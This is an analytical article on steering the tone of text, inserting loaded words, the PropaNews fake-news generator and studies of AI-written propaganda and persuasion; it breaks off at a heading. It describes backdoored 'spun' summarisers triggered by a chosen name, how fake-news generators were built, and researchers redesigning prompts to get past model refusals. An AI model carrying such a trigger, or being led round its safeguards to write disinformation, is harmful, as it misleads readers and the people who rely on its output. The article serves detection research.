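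The oldest measures, ROUGE and BLEU, score the overlap of single words and short sequences between two texts. Researchers designed them for summaries and translations. Inserting "illegal" before "rise" in the sentence "The town council approved the rise in library fines" keeps all nine original words and adds one, so the simplest ROUGE score is 0.95 out of 1. Inserting "shameful" or "massive" instead would give the same score. Changing "the rise" to "no rise" in the original sentence reverses its meaning but still scores 0.89. Neither ROUGE nor BLEU measures truthfulness, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) point out in *Spinning Language Models*.

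Other programs turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measure how close the two lists are. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, used this measure on a steering system for eight emotions. They also asked GPT-4o to score emotion and similarity of meaning. For the smallest of their three models, the results were:

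| Steering strength | Emotion score (0–100) | Similarity of meaning (0–1) | GPT-4o's similarity score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 | 76.8 |

Yong and colleagues call tone and task content "approximately orthogonal", meaning that one can change without affecting the other. This seems inconsistent with similarity scores that fall at every step, but the scores may overstate the loss of content. The perfect score in the top row comes from comparing unsteered text with itself, whereas two separate unsteered answers would differ because the software picks words partly at random. Similarity can also fall when only the tone changes, so a score of 0.80 is not enough to tell whether the facts changed too.

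An entailment test, in which a program judges whether one sentence must be true if another is, comes closer to the question. "The town council approved the illegal rise" entails that the council approved the rise, so a one-way test of whether the original facts survive will accept it. The same test will accept "the shameful rise", which adds a judgment but no new factual claim. A strict two-way test, which also checks whether the original entails the new version, should reject both because the original doesn't establish that the rise was illegal or shameful.

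People can make the same mistake if their instructions allow it. To check their dataset, Du and colleagues had one person and GPT-4o mini judge whether pairs of texts preserved the event. A change of intensity did not count as a failure unless the central event or outcome was "changed, contradicted, or omitted", and a text can add a claim without doing any of these. The human judge found the event preserved in all 80 items. Yet in one published example, the formal version adds a claim by reporting "unnecessary delays" at a restaurant, while the casual version says only that the customers waited longer.

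Du and colleagues then steered Llama towards a different tone from the one in its instructions. GPT-4o picked the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave almost the same result. The steered text kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases. This is strong evidence that steering can change tone without turning good news into bad, but steering could still add an accusation to a sentence while keeping its bad outcome. Du and colleagues warn that similar techniques could make messages more manipulative or misleading.

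Liu and colleagues' rewriting examples show that changing evaluative words can also change factual claims. Their system, an early trial that they said needed more work, was steered towards negativity and changed "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" to "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". The word "toxic" adds a claim about safety, and "bad" reverses the claim about the environment. A careful check would list every claim in the new version and look for support for each in the original. It would catch "toxic" and "illegal", and leave "shameful" for a person to judge as a matter of opinion.

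### Neutralising loaded words

The same techniques can remove charged wording. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with an editor's more neutral version. In one pair, the editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a game whose gameplay resembled another's. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58 per cent involved slanted wording of this kind, and 25 per cent involved words that affect how far a reader believes a claim, such as "revealing" a conspiracy where the editor preferred "alleging". Editors with less than a month's experience made 15 per cent of the neutralising edits but 34 per cent of all edits, so noticing such words may take practice.

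One of the team's two programs has a detector and an editor. The detector estimates the probability that each word is biased. The program then multiplies a learned list of numbers by that probability and adds the result to the word's internal state:

new state of word = old state + probability of bias × learned direction

This is close to activation steering, except that the strength varies from word to word. It barely changes words that the detector rates as harmless, so the editor can copy them. Larger changes to suspect words signal that they need replacing.

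In tests on sentences where a Wikipedia editor had changed a single word, the program reproduced the editor's version 46 per cent of the time. Deleting the word that the detector scored as most biased reproduced it 38 per cent of the time, so many of these words probably added little except bias. Human raters judged the program's sentences less biased than the originals, and the editors' versions slightly less biased still.

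The editors' versions also changed the meaning more, scoring 1.13 on the raters' scale compared with 1.00 for this program and 0.76 for a simpler one. This is probably because some of the charged words, such as "pilfered", also made accusations. The neutral version loses a fact if the accusation was true, and a program given only the sentence cannot check this.

Chat models can write neutral versions of loaded text on request, as GPT-4 did for one team in the 2025 Slavic contest. Other researchers have used activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal state, to counter political slant in the model's own answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models in 14 languages, in which larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers to a political questionnaire. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) and *Bias Beyond Borders*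 (2026) describe steering methods for reducing such leanings, and the second also aligns the directions across languages. The method in *Steering Towards Fairness* measures slant by counting ideological keywords, so an answer could lose the keywords and keep its slant. Balanced answers to a questionnaire also do not guarantee neutral wording in a news report.

### Models that slant only when a name appears

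All the methods so far apply a tone whenever the operator switches them on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can also train a model to slant its output only when the input mentions a chosen name, which they call "spinning" the model. A compromised summariser would handle most articles normally but write favourable summaries of any article about a particular politician or company.

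The attack works because a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a summariser can choose the most flattering one and still appear to work normally. When a program sorts reviews into positive and negative, each review has one right answer, so a hidden bias causes visible errors. In tests on summarising, translation and general writing, the altered models did 20 to 30 per cent better at producing the attacker's chosen slant, while their ROUGE and BLEU scores stayed close to normal. Those scores also wouldn't reveal an added word such as "illegal", so they are weak evidence that the summaries were accurate.

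The person using the model may not know about the slant. Many organisations build on models or training data from elsewhere, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the slant could carry over to new models built from a compromised one. Ordinary testing could easily miss it if few of the test articles contained the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that can detect the slant without access to the model's internals or knowledge of what form the slant takes, but the tester has to supply a list of names to try. The experiments used the smaller, more specialised models of 2021, so they don't show how easily the attack would work on a current chat model.

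## PropaNews, a system built to insert loaded words into news

*Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang, McKeown and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can insert a single loaded word into a news article and leave the rest almost untouched, whereas most steering methods set the tone of a whole text. The researchers used it to build PropaNews, a set of 2,256 real and doctored articles for training fake news detectors. Each doctored article contains a false sentence, and some also contain an added loaded word or an invented quotation. The work shows how a program can learn to add loaded words, but it shows little about their effect in accurate news, because the system added them only to articles it had already made false.

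### Why the team wrote fake news

Detectors need many examples of disinformation, which are hard to collect. Unreliable websites also publish true stories, so somebody has to check every claim, and false articles often disappear soon after publication. Earlier teams had used language models to write fake articles, but those articles were almost entirely false.

Huang and colleagues read about 40 human-written articles containing false claims and found that more than 55 per cent mixed false information with true, usually making only one or two false claims. About 33 per cent used propaganda techniques to make the false claims more convincing. The sample was small, but it gave the team two features to imitate.

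PropaNews starts from Timeline17, a collection of 4,535 articles about 17 major news events from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*.

### Replacing a key sentence

The system first changes a fact. A summarising program scores each sentence by how likely it is to belong in a summary, and the system removes the sentence with the highest score. BART, a language model from Facebook, then writes a replacement by infilling, which means filling a marked gap using the text on both sides.

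A fluent replacement may still be true. In one example, the original sentence reports an investigation into how a Nigerian military jet dropped two bombs on a camp for civilians. BART's replacement, "The camps were attacked by bomber planes", is vaguer but no less accurate. The team therefore trained BART with a reward that is higher when the original sentence does not entail the new one:

reward = −(probability that the original sentence entails the new one)

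A separate program estimates that probability. With the reward, the share of replacements that the original entailed fell from 7.8 to 3.2 per cent. The team used the same program to filter out the entailed replacements that remained.

Huang and colleagues used the reward only to train the model that generates the false sentence. They left it out when training the model that adds loaded words, so its training neither encouraged nor discouraged false adjectives.

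A sentence that passes this test can still be true, for instance if it reports some other fact about the event. About 400 paid online workers therefore searched for evidence, and the team kept only the sentences the workers judged inaccurate. The first version of the paper, *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (2022), reports that about 82 per cent of the generated articles were false before this check. Under the instructions in that version, workers had to choose "inaccurate" if they found no supporting evidence, so a few of the supposedly false sentences may be true but hard to confirm.

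### Choosing a position, then a word

After writing the false sentence, the system adds a propaganda technique to some articles. In 30 per cent of the fake articles it adds an appeal to authority, a made-up quotation that it attributes to a real expert or to someone named in the story. In another 30 per cent it adds loaded language, and the remaining 40 per cent contain only the false sentence.

Huang and colleagues trained the loaded-language model on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, in which annotators had marked 2,547 loaded spans. They wanted examples in which they could remove a charged word and train the model to put it back. Deleting "shameful" from "a shameful rise" leaves a complete and calmer phrase, but deleting a loaded noun or verb, such as "regime" or "rammed through", leaves a broken sentence. The team therefore used a grammar-analysis program to keep only spans in which an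 adjective modifies a noun or an adverb modifies a verb, which left 1,017 spans, or 40 per cent.

The filter checks a phrase's grammar but not its emotional charge. The corpus includes the phrase "a worldwide storm of outrage", which would pass because "worldwide" modifies "storm", even though "worldwide" is less emotional than "storm" or "outrage". Some of the training examples may therefore have taught the model to insert words with little charge. The filter also limits the model to one kind of loaded language, because the model learned to add modifiers but not to replace a neutral word with a loaded one, such as "government" with "regime".

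Because it had only a thousand examples, the team first trained BART to insert ordinary adjectives and adverbs, using more than 280,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

The simplest way to train the loaded-language model would be to give it an article with the charged words removed and have it write out the original in full. When Huang and colleagues considered this method, they found that BART failed to copy the rest of the text exactly about 25 per cent of the time. A model that rewrites a whole passage can make a mistake at any word, so if it miscopied one word in a thousand, about 26 per cent of 300-word passages would contain an error. In a news report, that error could change a name or the number of casualties.

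The team solved this by having the model choose where to insert a word before choosing the word itself. In the library example, the model would first mark a gap in "a ___ rise in library fines" and then fill it with a word such as "shameful". Unwanted changes to the surrounding text fell to about 2 per cent.

That is a large improvement in copying, but it doesn't measure content preservation. If the model put "illegal" in the gap and copied everything else perfectly, the result would count as a success.

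### From "clashes" to "deadly clashes"

The paper's example of loaded language has this problem. The system generated a sentence in which Tahrir Square in Cairo "was the scene of clashes between protesters and police on Wednesday". The loaded version changes "clashes" to "deadly clashes".

"Deadly" makes the sentence more alarming, but it also adds the claim that somebody died. If protesters and police had only pushed each other and thrown stones, adding the word would make a true sentence false. It is therefore closer to "illegal" in the library example than to "shameful". If people did die, "deadly" is accurate, and a careful editor might well add it. "Disgraceful" would have been a better illustration, because it condemns the clashes without adding a factual claim.

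The model's training may explain the choice. Newspapers often write about "deadly clashes" when people have been killed, so a model that learned where to put adjectives from hundreds of thousands of news articles would probably tend to produce the phrase. Huang and colleagues also say that loaded language often uses sensational adjectives or adverbs to exaggerate a statement, which makes it harder to distinguish from exaggeration, a separate technique in the corpus.

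Huang and colleagues treat human-written news in the same way. Their example of loaded language in a false article written by people is a sentence alleging "a million fraudulent votes" in one congressional district. "Fraudulent" is a charged word, and here it is also part of a false accusation of crime. They do not report how many of the system's inserted words add claims, so it is unclear whether "deadly" is typical of its output.

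### Whether the loaded words helped detectors

To test the dataset, Huang and colleagues trained two detectors on it, one based on RoBERTa and the other on Grover, a language model trained on news. They then tested how well each detector separated true from false human-written articles collected from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance (as a percentage) that a detector rates a random false article as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 50.

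| Detector and test articles | All of PropaNews | Without loaded language | Without loaded language or appeals to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 65.34 (±4.5) | 64.65 (±1.8) | 61.83 (±4.9) |
| Grover, PolitiFact | 60.43 (±6.2) | 56.93 (±5.3) | 52.82 (±3.3) |
| RoBERTa, Snopes | 53.03 (±3.7) | 51.92 (±3.4) | 52.77 (±2.7) |
| Grover, Snopes | 54.09 (±2.8) | 51.68 (±1.4) | 50.93 (±2.7) |

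The figures in brackets are standard deviations over four training runs. Including loaded language raised the average score in all four settings, by between 0.69 and 3.50 points. By a rough calculation, none of these gains is as large as twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The paper marks many scores as statistically significant, but those tests compare PropaNews with earlier generators, not with the version that lacks loaded words.

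The evidence is also mixed when loaded language is the only technique in the data. Compared with data containing neither technique, data with loaded language improved three of the four scores but lowered RoBERTa's score on Snopes from 52.77 to 50.78. Loaded words may well help a detector a little, but four runs are too few to establish this.

The improvement over earlier generators is clearer, though smaller than the abstract suggests. In it, Huang and colleagues report gains of 3.62 to 7.69 per cent in F1, but these numbers match differences in AUC in their results. The figures also come from comparing PropaNews articles that workers had checked with unchecked articles from the earlier generators. When none of the articles had been checked, the gains were 1.92 to 3.10 points. Human checking therefore accounts for a third to two-thirds of the gain reported in the abstract, depending on the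 setting.

RoBERTa's score on PolitiFact stopped improving after the team increased the unchecked data fivefold, and training on human-written false articles from Snopes still worked better. Huang and colleagues suggest that human disinformation differs from the generated articles in style and intent, and includes techniques that their system cannot produce.

### What readers reported

The team also asked online workers to rate the plausibility of 100 PropaNews articles, with three workers rating each article. The scale ran from 1 (likely to contain inaccurate information) to 3 (unlikely to contain it). PropaNews articles averaged 2.25, and articles from an earlier generator averaged 2.15.

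Workers then saw the sentence containing the propaganda and rated how much it had affected their answer. For articles judged highly plausible, 29.2 per cent of these ratings indicated a strong effect. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that their propaganda techniques make articles more plausible.

The survey cannot support that conclusion. Nobody rated the same articles without the propaganda, so there is no control, and people often misjudge what influenced them. The figure combines loaded language with invented quotations, which may affect readers differently. Workers also rated the effect of a whole sentence, so someone who saw "deadly clashes" could have been responding to the clashes rather than to the word "deadly".

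The 29.2 per cent also excludes readers who found an article implausible, some of whom may have done so because of the propaganda. Phillips and colleagues found that emotional wording usually made people believe headlines less. If a loaded word convinced some readers and made just as many others doubt the article, a survey of only the convinced readers would still make the word look effective.

### The missing comparison

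PropaNews contains about 1,128 fake articles and as many real ones. The approximate numbers show which combination is missing:

| Article | No technique added | Loaded word added | Invented quotation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,128 | 0 | 0 |
| With a false sentence | 450 | 340 | 340 |

In PropaNews, an added loaded word always accompanies a false sentence. A detector trained on these articles can learn to treat such words as a sign of falsehood, which may be useful against disinformation. But it could also wrongly flag an accurate report that calls a rise in library fines "shameful". The dataset has no examples that would teach the detector to avoid this mistake.

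PropaNews could supply material for testing loaded words in accurate news, because one model inserts the words and another writes the false sentences. Researchers could run the first model on real articles and discard any word, such as "deadly", that made a new claim. The team wanted to train fake-news detectors and had no particular reason to run such a test. The nearest evidence still comes from the paired headlines of Phillips and colleagues.

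### Restyling without a special system

In 2022 Huang and colleagues had to fine-tune models and devise a way to stop them altering the surrounding text. General chat models can now rewrite a passage in a stronger tone on request. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used four such models to produce about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages without fine-tuning them. The models started from human-written news, diplomats' posts and online debates, paraphrasing some passages and rewriting others to persuade more subtly or more strongly. They also wrote new texts from short factual summaries.

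Two annotators checked 400 of the English results. Both accepted 88.2 per cent as persuasive, faithful to the facts and consistent with the instructions. On the persuasion-related criteria alone, they accepted 97.69 per cent, so factual accuracy was the main difficulty, although most of the errors were minor. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2 per cent error rate in PropaNews, which includes any change to the surrounding words but does not measure whether the inserted word is true. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

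The stronger versions contained more comparative and superlative adverbs than the human originals, which partly supports Huang and colleagues' focus on modifiers. But the models changed much more than adverbs. The stronger versions averaged 87 words, compared with 72 for the originals and 79 for plain paraphrases, so the models may have added new claims as well as new adjectives. The originals were also already persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models add emotional charge to a neutral report.

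Programs detected persuasion more accurately in the stronger versions than in human writing, with F1 scores about 5 per cent higher on average. For the subtler versions, scores fell by about 20 per cent. Some of those texts may have become less persuasive, in which case the programs were partly right not to label them as persuasive.

*PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), a project that included two of the PropaNews researchers, came closer to adding loaded language to accurate news. GPT-3.5 reduced real articles to neutral summaries, and GPT-4 rewrote the summaries to serve a chosen party's aims, using randomly selected propaganda techniques. This produced 1,090 articles about politics and the war in Ukraine. Unlike PropaNews, the method does not require a false sentence, but GPT-4 could reshape the whole story, and human readers checked only for obvious errors. Liu, Ai and colleagues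 warn that the articles probably contain propaganda that they did not label.

PropaNews data do seem to help detectors find propaganda in human writing, though less than the headline result suggests. A small fine-tuned model reportedly overlapped with the labelled passages 203 per cent better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but that test used articles generated by PropaNews. On the human-written test set of only about 24 articles, GPT-4 Turbo's overlap score was 0.165 out of 1. The small model scored 0.179 after training on similar human-written articles, and 0.243 after further training on the synthetic war articles.

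More recent datasets are larger but less relevant to the insertion of a single word. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had three models attack 972 press releases from American government agencies and laboratories. Each model applied 23 techniques to every release in two formats, producing 134,136 texts in total, including 5,832 for loaded language. These texts are hostile responses to the press releases rather than reworded versions of them, so they combine a change of tone with new arguments.

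In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) generated 6,798 fake articles from claims that Snopes had checked. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, caught over 90 per cent of the articles built around a false statement, but only 60 to 66 per cent of those that slightly altered true facts. Every article in the set is fake, so the results don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag real news. Articles that cited invented authorities were easier to catch, probably because a program can check whether a source exists. Articles with the tone and structure of ordinary journalism were harder to catch. Sober wording may therefore be more useful than loaded language to someone trying to pass off a false story.

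### What to publish

Huang and colleagues recognised that others could use their generator to spread fake news. They list political deception, false medical advice and fabricated legal evidence among the possible harms. So they chose to publish the detectors and the generated articles but withhold the generator. Their page on the code-sharing site GitHub provides the articles and the PolitiFact and Snopes test sets.

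This was a reasonable compromise in 2022, but it had drawbacks for both safety and research. The paper describes the method in detail, and the underlying model and corpus were public, so a skilled programmer could probably have rebuilt the system. The published data also include over a thousand fake articles about real events, some with invented quotations attributed to real people. Researchers cannot easily check the 25 and 2 per cent figures or find out how often the system inserts a word like "deadly".

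Later teams have made different choices:

| Work | Model-written texts | Did the team publish its generator or instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | about 1,128 | No |
| Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024 | 1,090 | Yes |
| Kao and colleagues, 2025 | 134,136 | No, only an outline |
| Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026 | about 65,000 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 6,798 | Yes |

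Kao and colleagues withheld their exact prompt because they feared it would enable harmful uses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fake articles remain available to propagandists long after detectors have changed, and that a list of what detectors miss could show propagandists how to evade them. They published anyway, arguing that nobody can fix weaknesses that researchers keep hidden.

The case for secrecy is weaker for loaded language than it was in 2022, because asking a model to make a passage more forceful is ordinary editing and needs no special system. Secrecy could still matter for instructions that get around a model's safeguards. Models often refused to write fake news, so Wang and colleagues had to redesign their instructions. Even then, two researchers who checked 480 drafts found seven refusals and 17 drafts in which the model had corrected the false statement it was supposed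 to promote.

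## What chat models write when asked for propaganda, and what moves readers

Researchers have asked chat models for slanted articles and examined the responses. These audits can show whether a model complies and how much loaded language it uses, but only experiments on readers can show whether the articles persuade anyone.

### Requests for propaganda

For *When Agents Persuade*, Julia Jose and two colleagues at New York University used a small OpenAI model to reduce each of 1,000 news articles, 553 of them classed as propaganda, to a short thesis. Some theses are mundane, such as the claim that Bahrain is ready to welcome more Filipino workers. The team then asked three chat models to write both propaganda and neutral news from such theses. The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Mistral Small 3 from the French company Mistral, all dating from 2024 or January 2025.

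The team had fine-tuned a detector on news articles to decide whether a whole article was propaganda. It sorted the models' output as follows:

| Model | Classed as propaganda when asked for propaganda | Classed as propaganda when asked for neutral news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Llama also complied with the requests, but its figure is 77 per cent because the detector classified nearly a quarter of its attempts as too mild to count.

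A second set of detectors counted individual techniques, sentence by sentence. All three models used more loaded language per article than human propagandists did, and more exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling). GPT-4o used appeals to fear about four times as often as the human writers, and Mistral about twice as often. Name-calling was the exception, with Llama using about a third as much as people did, Mistral about half as much, and GPT-4o about the same amount. The published examples also differ in register. A model wrote a warning about the "poisonous grasp of plastic", while a human writer accused somebody of spouting "ridiculous crap".

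The counts don't show that chat models are more inclined than propagandists to use charged words. The prompt asked for a one-sided article in a passionate and urgent tone, so the team had partly asked for the loaded language it then counted. The human writers had no such instruction, and some of them were probably trying to pass for ordinary reporters. The counts are also per article, so a difference in length would affect them.

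When told to write neutral news without loaded language, all three models used less of it than human-written articles that were not propaganda. For GPT-4o, the published test statistics imply that every propaganda article in the comparison contained more loaded language than every neutral one. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models could use more or less loaded language on request. It is weaker evidence about adding loaded language to accurate text, because the propaganda instruction also let the models distort the thesis and pick facts to suit it.

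### How well the detectors matched human judgement

Two of the authors and a colleague from their laboratory checked 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's labels. One of them read all 200 and the others read 100 each. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on which articles were propaganda was 0.81 to 0.85 among the readers, and 0.86 to 0.97 between the readers' labels and the detector's. The detector's labels differed from those of the person who read all 200 on 13 articles. The detector had flagged all 13 and the person considered them acceptable, so the detector may slightly overstate the amount of propaganda. The readers did not check articles by GPT-4o or Mistral, the two models with scores of 99 per cent.

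The detector for loaded language also agreed with the readers about as closely as they agreed with each other, at 0.70 to 0.75. However, that check compared the number of charged passages in each article and treated every count of four or more as the same. Llama's propaganda articles contained 24 techniques on average in a later test, so the check is weak evidence of how accurately the detector counts in the most heated ones. The detector also flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows", which is ordinary business writing. Someone praying for "our state" after an earthquake triggered the detector for flag-waving.

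### Models that refused

Other models refused the same request, including OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o and o3 is newer, so OpenAI's models did not become steadily stricter or laxer over time. Jose and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards are inconsistent even within one company.

Refusing one blunt request is limited evidence that a model is safe, though, because Wang and colleagues got past most refusals by redesigning their instructions. Developers have also released several generations of models since these seven, so the percentages, which date from early 2025, are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do.

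### Training a model to write neutral articles instead

Jose and colleagues found that a general instruction to avoid propaganda did not alone prevent GPT-4o from writing it. They therefore fine-tuned Llama on pairs of articles that argued the same thesis, one as propaganda and one neutrally. They trained it to answer requests for propaganda with a neutral article, where another model might refuse.

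They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the neutral articles, as examples to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both members of each pair and makes the neutral one more probable relative to the other. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and comparison in one step. It adjusts the model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

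loss = −log p(neutral) + λ × log(1 + odds(propaganda) ÷ odds(neutral))

p is the probability that the model gives an article, averaged over its tokens, and the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the neutral article. The second falls as the propaganda version becomes less likely relative to the neutral one, and λ sets the weight of that comparison. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the neutral article and 0.5 for the propaganda, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the logarithm in the second term is 0.51. If training moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the logarithm drops to 0.17.

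The team then gave each version of Llama the original request for propaganda, which the training had not included, with 250 new theses.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO did best on both measures. DPO left twice as many articles classed as propaganda as supervised fine-tuning did, but slightly fewer techniques per article. The propaganda detector evidently responds to more than the number of charged phrases.

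The same detectors measured whether the training had worked, and the propaganda detector had also sorted the news articles in the training pairs. The model could have learned to avoid the features this detector responds to while remaining slanted in other ways. To test this, two people read 50 of the ORPO model's articles without knowing the detector's labels. One judged 49 not to be propaganda, and the other judged that none were. The sample is small, but the result is so one-sided that most of the improvement is probably real.

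The protection only works when people use the retrained model. Meta has published Llama's weights, so a propagandist can keep using the original. Retraining makes more sense for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, where customers can't swap the model. The company would first want to know whether the model could still write a legitimate opinion column or a food bank appeal, but the tests covered only requests for propaganda.

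### Slant that nobody requested

Journalists mostly use chat models for ordinary work, such as tidying a draft. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) looked for bias that this might introduce. They had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and write its own articles on the same topics. The versions were unlabeled, and six people rated all of them on seven-point scales for racial bias, gender bias, political lean, tone and apparent factual accuracy.

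GPT-4o rarely added bias. Its edits mostly moved articles towards the middle of the scales, with the typical warm article losing about 1.2 points on tone and the typical hostile one gaining about 0.6. With so few articles, neither shift was statistically significant. Some of the movement may also be regression to the mean, because Kaeberlein and Alikhani grouped the articles by their original ratings. An article that six people happen to rate unusually high or low tends to get a more moderate rating the next time, even if the text hasn't changed.

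The edited articles seemed 0.3 points more factual than the originals on average, while the articles GPT-4o wrote from scratch seemed 0.4 points less factual. Articles with a polite tone also tended to get higher ratings for accuracy. Kaeberlein and Alikhani worry that a model can make a weak or harmful argument sound reasonable by smoothing its tone, and that neutral rewriting may remove minorities' perspectives from stories about them. The first worry fits the headline experiments, in which people believed false claims more when the wording was plain. If that worry is justified, an editor who uses a chat model to remove loaded words from an inaccurate article will make the inaccuracy harder to spot.

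Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, ran a much larger test of political slant. They took 2,100 human-written articles on seven subjects, from sport to gun control, and gave nine language models a summary of each. Every model wrote three articles per summary: one with a left-wing slant, one with a right-wing slant and one with no slant requested. That produced 56,700 articles. Classifiers then estimated the probability that each text was left-wing or right-wing, and the team calculated:

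lean = P(right) − P(left)

shift = lean of the generated article − lean of the original

For example, if an original scores 0.3 for right and 0.4 for left, its lean is −0.1. If the generated version scores 0.2 and 0.6, its lean is −0.4, so it has shifted by −0.3, to the left. Using the original as a baseline matters because the classifiers are themselves biased. One of the two in this study tended to label text "left" and the other "right", so the team averaged their scores.

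Even when no slant was requested, most models trained to follow instructions moved to the left of the human articles, and GPT-4 moved furthest. But Google's Gemma Instruct stayed close to neutral whatever the request. "Base" models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, stayed much nearer the centre. The slant therefore seems to come largely from later training, though the study doesn't identify which part is responsible.

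A leftward shift need not involve loaded words, and it may partly reflect how little information the models had. They were given only a summary of at most 500 characters and had to make up the rest, including what each side said where the original might have quoted both. That left plenty of room for slant. In the smaller study, articles that GPT-4o wrote itself leaned left of the originals by 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, while those it only edited hardly moved. Both differences are too small to rely on, but they are consistent with the plausible idea that a model adds less of its own slant when someone else supplies the facts.

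Asking a model to persuade without specifying a style falls somewhere between the two kinds of audit. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that models given such requests tended to use rational argument, leaning slightly towards negative emotions such as anger and sadness. Models can therefore use some emotional language without being asked, but its heavy use in the propaganda audit is probably due in good part to the instruction.

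### Propaganda compared with no article at all

The standard experiment on readers predates ChatGPT. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. The team gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a sentence or two stating each article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic.

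In December 2021 the team surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading about them. The researchers had summed up the thesis of each original article in one plain sentence, and they counted how many people agreed with it.

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
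| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and examples | 46.4% |
| The same, using the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

Reading one unedited GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, almost as much as reading the real propaganda did. With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the real propaganda. The last row overstates the effect, though, because the researchers used the same survey results to pick the best article on each topic. Some of those articles will have come top by luck, and a propagandist choosing before publication would not know which articles would come top.

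The experiment is strong evidence that a machine-written article can persuade, but it did not measure how much the loaded words contributed. The comparison group read no article, while the other participants read claims, supporting details and an argument, often about a subject they may never have considered, along with any charged wording. No group read the same articles without the charged words, so all 19 points might have come from the claims.

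Of the people who read the original propaganda articles, 47.4 per cent agreed with what the articles argued, but only 38.7 per cent called them trustworthy. At least some readers must therefore have agreed with the argument without trusting the text, although about a quarter would have agreed without reading anything.

### Facts compared with stories and values

Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles and compared methods of persuasion. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word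 message by the same model, so results from one format may not carry over to the other.

The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. One told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others asked it to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, or to concentrate on facts and evidence. The factual strategy worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the basic instruction.

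To find out why, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim corresponded to a further 0.30 points. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be much weaker or stronger. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other strategies.

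Many of the extra claims were wrong. When that model concentrated on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent, apparently because models run short of true facts when they try to produce a great many. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because a version of Llama that the team told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

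None of the eight strategies changed the emotional charge of the wording while keeping everything else the same, so the advantage of facts over appeals to values doesn't show that loaded language is ineffective. A story differs from a list of statistics in content as well as tone, and a message full of facts can also be full of charged words. The count of claims would include some loaded words, such as "illegal", but not others, such as "shameful". A model that made many accusations would score highly for information, and its writing might also sound furious.

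### Emphatic words

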